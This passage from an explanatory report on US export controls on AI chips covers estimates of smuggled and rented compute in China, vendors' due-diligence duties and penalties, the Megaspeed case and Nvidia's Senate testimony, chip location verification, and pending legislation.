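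Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that seizures from the syndicate total more than 100 million ringgit (about $24 million) across at least five cases. That is less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion gap, although the seizures and the trade data cover different years.

If the whole gap were H100 servers at the price in the Lui indictment, it would represent about 91,000 H100s. It would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the average price per unit of computing power in Epoch AI's estimate of the Supermicro case, which included many B200s. The Malaysian route would then account for 14 to 27 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000, which is meant to cover smuggling by every route.

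Records of individual shipments show far less. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. It counted only chips named in the documents, so it considers its findings an underestimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth of chips on a single day in March 2025. Tom's Hardware also notes that some chips go to Vietnam legitimately, for testing.

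### How much computing power China rents

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them into China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the finished models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Fortune (2025).

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100-equivalents in other countries (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). It assigned a plausible range to each known project, ran a simulation, and scaled the result up to account for unreported rentals. The largest unknown is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor involving ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle.

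ChinaTalk calls this the most uncertain of its estimates. It asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would answer. Estimates also depend on whether they count chips that a Chinese company owns abroad or planned capacity that isn't running yet.

Electricity capacity gives another estimate of the amount, but the result can vary tenfold depending on how much of the power goes to AI chips. Industry sources quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* believe about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that half could run 560,000 H200s. But data centres also store files and run websites on ordinary processors. If accelerators used only a tenth of the power, the number would be 56,000. Newer chips would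 raise both figures, and neither includes chips outside Malaysia.

Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, so a partner can comply and still rent almost half its capacity to Chinese companies.

Chinese developers seem able to use overseas chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. In training, most of the data moves between chips inside the data centre, and the developer only has to send the training data there and get the finished model back. Moonshot's heavy use of rented chips overseas also suggests that distance is not a serious obstacle. China's restrictions on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

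### China's compute by source

ChinaTalk's estimates, made in 2026 from data that run mostly to the end of 2025, add up as follows:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16 percent |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16 percent |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32 percent |
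| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36 percent |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100 percent |

The total is about 14 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Its range is probably too wide, because ChinaTalk seems to have added the four low figures to get the bottom of the range and the four high figures to get the top. The true total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction.

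Epoch AI's statement that smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute does not count rented chips. If the number of smuggled H100-equivalents is 660,000 rather than ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000, smuggled chips make up 33 percent of the chips inside China, but 22 percent of the total when rented chips are included.

ChinaTalk checked its total against a second study, which estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models. It also produced a figure of about 2.8 million, although it used a different method and the results were compared only at the end. A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the official meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million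 for chips inside China.

A large part of China's domestic compute probably depended on a failure to enforce US controls, because TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in breach of them. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips in the table, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. The 910B has one main logic die and the 910C has two, so these chips needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC's output was enough in principle for all of them, though some of its dies would have failed or remained in storage, and SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used.

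Epoch AI reported in 2026 that, on paper, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of new computing power after official exports of Nvidia chips paused. If Huawei produces the 880,000 H100-equivalents expected for 2026, it could roughly double China's domestic total in a year.

The table also undervalues the H20. Its memory is about 1.2 times as fast as the H100's, so China's 1.5 million H20s have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s. Even if all 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate were B200s, they would have only as much bandwidth as about 1.1 million H100s. For running finished models, the chips that the US government let Nvidia sell may matter more than all the smuggled chips.

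### Do the leaks defeat the controls?

Smuggled and rented chips together make up 52 percent of ChinaTalk's total, so they roughly double the computing power that China would otherwise have. A doubling shortens the American lead in AI by about three months, according to the formula based on the Institute for Progress estimate. Many supporters of the controls hope to secure a lead of one or two years, so a three-month loss would be large but would not erase the lead.

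Chinese companies would probably have far more chips if they could buy them freely. The licence applications covered 3.4 million H200s and AMD chips, more than seven times the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in over two years. Even if applicants exaggerated their needs, smuggling seems to meet only a small part of demand.

Smuggled chips also cost more. Epoch AI lists one deal in which servers with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million sold for $103 million, and another in which $180 million of hardware sold for $230 million. Buyers can't count on Nvidia to service smuggled chips, which makes a large cluster riskier to run. But the shortage has not always been severe. CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

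The controls have not kept the newest chips out of China. According to Epoch AI, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their combined computing power tripled because smugglers moved to Blackwell chips. Smuggled computing power therefore grew slightly faster than computing power sold worldwide, which grows 2.5-fold a year. If smuggling kept up that pace, China's smuggled chips would not shrink as a share of the world's computing power, whereas chips from a one-off purchase would.

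Rented chips are easier to cut off, because they stay in data centres whose owners want to keep buying from Nvidia. If the November rule ended all foreign rentals, China would lose about 36 percent of the computing power in ChinaTalk's total. Some of the affected companies could then look for smuggled chips. Epoch AI believes the H20 restriction of April 2025 had already increased the incentive to smuggle.

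## What enforcement requires of vendors and their sales channels

BIS cannot track every server worldwide, so the chip controls depend on companies checking their own customers. Chip designers, server makers, distributors and data centre operators have to find out who will use the chips, and refuse a sale if the answers aren't credible. Nvidia's record of checking customers became a political issue in November 2026 because of its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China.

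### What a seller is supposed to know

Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, National Law Review notes, so a seller who strongly suspects that a server is going to Shanghai legally "knows" it. Sellers often ask buyers for an end-use statement declaring who will use the goods and where, but a signed statement doesn't protect a seller who has good reason to disbelieve it.

According to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025), BIS enforces the Entity List under strict liability, so an unlicensed shipment to a listed company is a violation regardless of what the seller knew. BIS does consider the seller's knowledge when it sets the penalty. Liability under the November 2026 control on rented computing depends on what the seller knew, so the seller's records are its main defence.

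BIS calls warning signs "red flags" and expects sellers to resolve them before shipping. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* finds many of the signs from BIS's May 2025 guidance in recent court cases. In one, prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company, with sending AI chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The complaint describes several signs:

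- The company came into existence 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips.
- Its papers named freight forwarders, which only move goods, as the final users.
- Its customers had no apparent history of using such chips and no equipment to run them.
- A company in China paid about $1 million, although the papers listed other buyers.

Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation. New companies are common in a fast-growing industry, for example, and a corporate group may pay its bills from another country. But a seller who sees all four has much less excuse for ignoring them.

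A buyer's power supply is harder to fake than its paperwork, and BIS advises sellers to consider whether a data centre has enough power, cooling and space for its order. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H200s need about 12.5 megawatts, so a buyer who can't show a power supply of roughly that size probably plans to send some of the chips elsewhere. Site visits are less reliable. The Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants staged dummy servers for inspectors.

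### Looking behind the buyer's name

Sellers also have to find out who owns the buyer, since a Chinese parent triggers the licence requirement. The suspended rule on firms at least half owned by listed companies would have gone further. Mondaq reports that BIS described an "affirmative duty" to determine ownership. A seller who knew that a listed company held a stake had to find out how large it was.

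It is unclear whether any of that duty survives the suspension. Crowell & Moring advises clients that the red flag on ownership still applies. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also suspended the rule's changes to part 732 of the regulations, which contains the list of red flags (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The question matters less for AI chips, because the November 2026 rule has its own ownership check.

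A company can also depend heavily on a Chinese business that owns none of its shares. In 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, borrowed money from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, and pledged its entire business as collateral, according to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*. A seller who looked only at Speedmatrix's shareholders would have missed the loan.

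### Duties added in November 2026

The rule on rented computing requires sellers to check their customers' customers. A company that ships accelerators to a foreign data centre must be able to show BIS how that data centre screens its tenants, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. The National Law Review (2026) describes most of the other duties:

| Duty | Who must do it | When |
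|---|---|---|
| Collect and keep records of the data centre's customer checks | Anyone supplying a foreign data centre | Before the sale |
| Warn the recipient that a later switch to restricted use needs BIS's permission | Sellers shipping without a licence | With the transaction |
| Report each sale to an American-owned buyer in the five newly controlled countries | The supplier | By the first business day of the next month |
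| Get permission for a change to restricted use | The data centre's owner or operator | Before the change |

The monthly report identifies the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any other users. It also lists the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can compare these reports with customs records or inspectors' findings, but the reports don't show where a server goes after the sale.

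Under the rule, BIS also presumes that a seller knows of a prohibited use if the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, unless the seller resolves the problem first. Suppose an operator in Poland orders 100 servers with a total of 800 H200s, or 12.7 million TPP, and refuses to identify its tenants because of confidentiality agreements. A seller that ships anyway would have to overcome the presumption, so it risks a violation even if every tenant turns out to be Polish.

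The duty can extend further down the chain. WilmerHale points out that a data centre's tenant may be a permitted company that trains or provides models for a Chinese one. The server maker would then need information about a business three steps away, with which it has no contract.

### Penalties and BIS's resources

BIS handles civil cases, and the Justice Department prosecutes people who break the rules knowingly or wilfully. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum civil penalty is twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum of more than $300,000, whichever is greater. For the $7.6 million server order in the Lui case, the maximum would be $15.2 million. According to Morrison Foerster, companies can also face probation, outside reporting and audits, and BIS can revoke export licences.

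Settlements vary widely in size. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, resolved civil and criminal cases over exports to a Chinese organisation on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster puts the administrative penalty at $95 million and the forfeitures at $45 million. In January 2026 a European company settled for $1.5 million after its Chinese subsidiary transferred chipmaking items to a foundry on the same list.

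Fines on that scale would hardly affect the largest vendor. Nvidia's profit in the quarter to 25 October 2026 averaged more than $140 million every five hours. Losing permission to export would hurt Nvidia far more, but imposing that penalty would also damage the US AI industry. The threat is more credible against a distributor that the industry can replace.

Investigations burden even companies that face no charges. Fortune (2026) reports that Supermicro, which is not a defendant in the smuggling case against its co-founder, has opened an internal investigation and disclosed a second subpoena from the US securities regulator.

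BIS has few people to do this work. In 2025 it had one export control officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since raised the agency's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement. If the roughly $55 million that BIS spent on enforcement grew at the same rate, it would reach about $68 million, about 3 percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

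The government says enforcement has nonetheless increased. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today. They also said penalties in all export control cases were 18 times as high as under President Biden. A few large settlements could account for most of that increase, so higher penalties don't show that BIS now catches a larger share of violations.

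### Megaspeed: 136,000 chips in, 86,000 counted

Megaspeed started in 2023 and rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 of them, worth $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that Bloomberg analysed. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports, which would be worth $1.7 billion at the average import price.

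More than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of them at the data centres. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carried Bloomberg's findings. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China.

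The gap between the customs records and Nvidia's site count does not show where the missing chips are. Some could have been in warehouses or on their way to a data centre when Nvidia counted. The customs figures could also contain errors, or include chips that Megaspeed imported for someone else. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

Storage is a plausible explanation for a few weeks, but less so over time, because stored chips earn no rent and soon lose value as newer models come out. Counting chips by serial number on a single day, in warehouses as well as data centres, would settle most of the question. Electricity records would also help, because running 50,000 more chips would take at least 60 megawatts.

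Later evidence has added to the suspicion without proving diversion. In November 2026 Bloomberg found loan documents describing Blackwell equipment at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed and its former head, Alice Huang. One document gave the serial number of a GB300 rack with 72 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Exporting such a rack to China without a licence has always been illegal. But 72 chips are a tiny part of the 50,000, and Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the equipment, according to UA.News' *Nvidia Blackwell systems installed at Shanghai data center*.

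Reuters reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts from 2024 and 2025. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* describes two entries involving Alibaba's subsidiary Apex: a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, which suggests large racks rather than ordinary eight-chip servers. The entries amended an agreement to supply computing power from data centres outside China, and the records do not show hardware reaching China or identify its users.

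Much of this business, including rentals to Chinese customers, may have been legal at the time. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that Singaporean companies could buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026. Megaspeed's large purchases and ties to Alibaba therefore gave Nvidia reason to look more closely, but were not in themselves violations.

### Two years of inquiries

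The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the next month, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and questioned Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

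Nvidia's public statements gave little sign of its concerns about Megaspeed. In October 2025, four months after blocking sales to the company, Nvidia told CNBC that it had visited Megaspeed's sites again and found "a small commercial cloud", according to CryptoRank. The statement did not disclose the block. Nvidia may have believed that Megaspeed was a real cloud company and still considered it too risky to supply.

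Megaspeed also continued to receive equipment with Nvidia chips, worth more than $800 million in about eight months after July 2025, according to shipping records reviewed by the *New York Times* and cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The *New York Times* reporters concluded that Nvidia had at times flouted its own block list. Because server makers and distributors sell most of Nvidia's hardware, the records alone don't show whether Nvidia approved these deliveries, failed to tell its partners about the block or could not stop them.

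On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List. Alibaba says the listing of Apex is a mistake and that Apex never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The two departments have promised to pursue any crime by Megaspeed but have announced no charges against it or Huang. Singapore is continuing its own inquiry.

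Chris McGuire questioned how much the listing would achieve, because BIS left out the footnote that would extend it to a wider range of foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced accelerators made in Taiwan. Megaspeed still needs a licence for those, and BIS will review any application with a presumption of denial. The missing footnote matters mainly for less powerful foreign-made chips.

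### "Our customers' customers' customer"

Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that Nvidia's largest systems were too heavy to smuggle. He reversed that position at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

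Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law. He said diversion happened further down the supply chain, "from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia in its smuggling investigations, but a person familiar with them told NPR that the company is not viewed as a target.

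Nvidia is at a distance from the final users of its chips, and several people outside the company share some of its frustration. Daniel Newman, who runs the technology research firm Futurum, said Nvidia had made its best efforts in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient". He thinks regulators should tell companies exactly what they want.

Nvidia was able to observe Megaspeed, however. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner, and Nvidia's staff visited its sites. Huang testified that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", after which Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the no-sell list. Under the November 2026 rule, a seller would be presumed to have knowledge if a data centre failed to provide enough information for the seller's checks. The 2025 rules were less explicit, but a customer's resistance to an inspection was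 already an obvious warning sign.

US export rules prohibit vendors from selling controlled chips when they know the sale would violate the rules. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, so a vendor can't avoid liability by ignoring warning signs. Vendors therefore need to check who their customers are, where the chips will go and who will use them, including when they sell through distributors. Conflicts of interest can weaken these checks. An executive with a personal tie to a customer should disclose it and stay out of compliance decisions about that customer.

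Critics say Nvidia put too little effort into checking its buyers. About three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, or roughly one for every $2.5 billion of data centre sales in the quarter to July 2026. The *New York Times* found that since 2022 Nvidia had spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding the team. These figures make it doubtful that Nvidia could investigate many customers closely, but they don't measure the quality of its checks, since software and outside firms can do some of the work.

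It was also unclear who led export compliance. According to lawmakers, Huang described Teter as responsible for it, but Teter told them he was not in charge.

Nvidia requires buyers of powerful servers to certify how and where they will use them and to accept inspections. Those checks have not always worked. Taiwanese prosecutors accuse nine people of working with an Nvidia employee and Supermicro staff to smuggle 74 Blackwell servers worth nearly $40 million. Epoch AI also counts the chips in a $120 million deal as smuggled, even though the order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

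Server makers and distributors often have information that Nvidia lacks. Bloomberg traced the Shanghai rack's serial number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, through a public warranty database. Gigabyte said it follows the law but declined to name the original buyer. If every seller had to give investigators its buyer records, the investigators could follow a rack from one owner to the next until they reached someone who could not account for it.

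Lawmakers also blame the Commerce Department, which took more than two years to list Megaspeed after starting its investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay and asked whether Nvidia knew its client. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused the department of approving Nvidia's exports and reportedly silencing investigators, according to Hendrix's transcript.

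Nvidia has formed an export control committee and promised to appoint a chief compliance officer and a vice-president of national security. It has also promised to require cloud customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use software called Fleet Intelligence, which can report where the chips are.

### How a chip can prove where it is

A chip could report its position by satellite or internet address, but its owner might falsify either. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative based on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

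maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore queries a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away by fibre, since the signal has to make a round trip. The chip could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

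A quick answer can prove that a chip is nearby, but a slow one could be due to network congestion rather than distance. Near a border, even a quick answer may not show which country the chip is in. A chip that answers a landmark in Hanoi within 5 milliseconds could be in the Chinese city of Nanning, about 330 kilometres away. Using several landmarks in different directions would narrow the area.

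The method also has gaps that more landmarks would not close:

- **Chips in boxes:** a chip without power cannot answer, and Huang testified that servers often stay packed for weeks or months.
- **Isolated networks:** a smuggler can run chips without connecting them to the landmark.
- **Stolen identities:** if someone extracts the secret key from a chip, a device near the landmark could answer in its place.
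- **Remote tenants:** a chip that really is in Malaysia may be working for a company in Beijing.

Even so, inspectors can start with the chips that fail to respond. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips had still not connected after several months, BIS could have asked to see the chips with those serial numbers. The older chips already in China would be much harder to add to such a system.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional location software. The companies that opt in are mostly those with nothing to hide, so supporters of controls want a legal requirement. Nvidia opposed one, and an industry group it belongs to said that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia's decision to require its own software weakens the objection about feasibility, although a determined smuggler may be able to defeat software that works with cooperative customers.

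The security objection is that any feature outsiders can contact might give hackers a way in. The risk depends on the design, since a chip that only signs a short message exposes much less than one running software that can read its workload or shut it down. Customers may still doubt that the feature does only what the manufacturer says, especially if they can't inspect the code.

Data centre operators also worry about privacy, because regular location reports could reveal when they open a new site or move equipment. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking only which country each chip is in and deleting old results. Foreign governments might remain suspicious, since an American agency would still have a partial record of their computing infrastructure. Beijing cited American calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025, before Washington had required any tracking.

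### The bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a location or inventory mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. It would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The reporting duty may matter as much as the mechanism, because a company that must report what it finds can no longer keep a suspicious customer on a private block list while publicly saying it sees no problem.

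The AI Overwatch Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that the version introduced in the House would give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and let it block them by joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority to stop a licence the president wanted.

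The latest text would block Blackwell-class sales to China for 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The remote-access provisions, which the White House helped write, could give BIS's November rule a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act could do the same. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January, but the Senate has not passed it.

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). As of early December, Congress still had to release and pass the final text. It has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the two measures have a good chance of becoming law. But in 2025, Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to remove another chip export measure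 from that year's bill.

As of 11 November, the administration had offered technical advice on the measures but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### Costs for small sellers and foreign clouds

A reseller with ten customers needs the same legal knowledge as one with a thousand. Suppose a small distributor sells 20 servers a year at $281,000 each, or $5.6 million in total, and hires one compliance specialist for $150,000. The salary equals 2.7 percent of its sales, which could be most of its profit. A company with $1 billion in sales could employ 20 such specialists for 0.3 percent of its sales.

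Small resellers may also have trouble getting the information. A large server maker can refuse to supply a data centre that won't disclose its tenants, but a small distributor that insists on disclosure may lose the order to a less careful competitor. Large suppliers might stop serving unfamiliar buyers to avoid the risk, even if those buyers have done nothing wrong.

Cloud companies have to ask new questions about their customers. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions about who ultimately benefits from the work, where the customer's parent company is and whether linked data centres share the load. A company that rents out chips by the hour through an automated website would have to collect much of this information before a customer could start. Morrison Foerster also recommends logging who uses the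 system and from where, and writing audit rights into contracts.

Some of these burdens fall only on foreign companies. American-owned clouds in the five newly controlled countries, for example, are exempt from the licence requirement. Nvidia's new software requirement also applies only to customers outside the United States. A small operator in Kuala Lumpur that rents only to Malaysian hospitals may therefore wait longer for its chips, report more about them and pay more to comply than a large American company in the same city.
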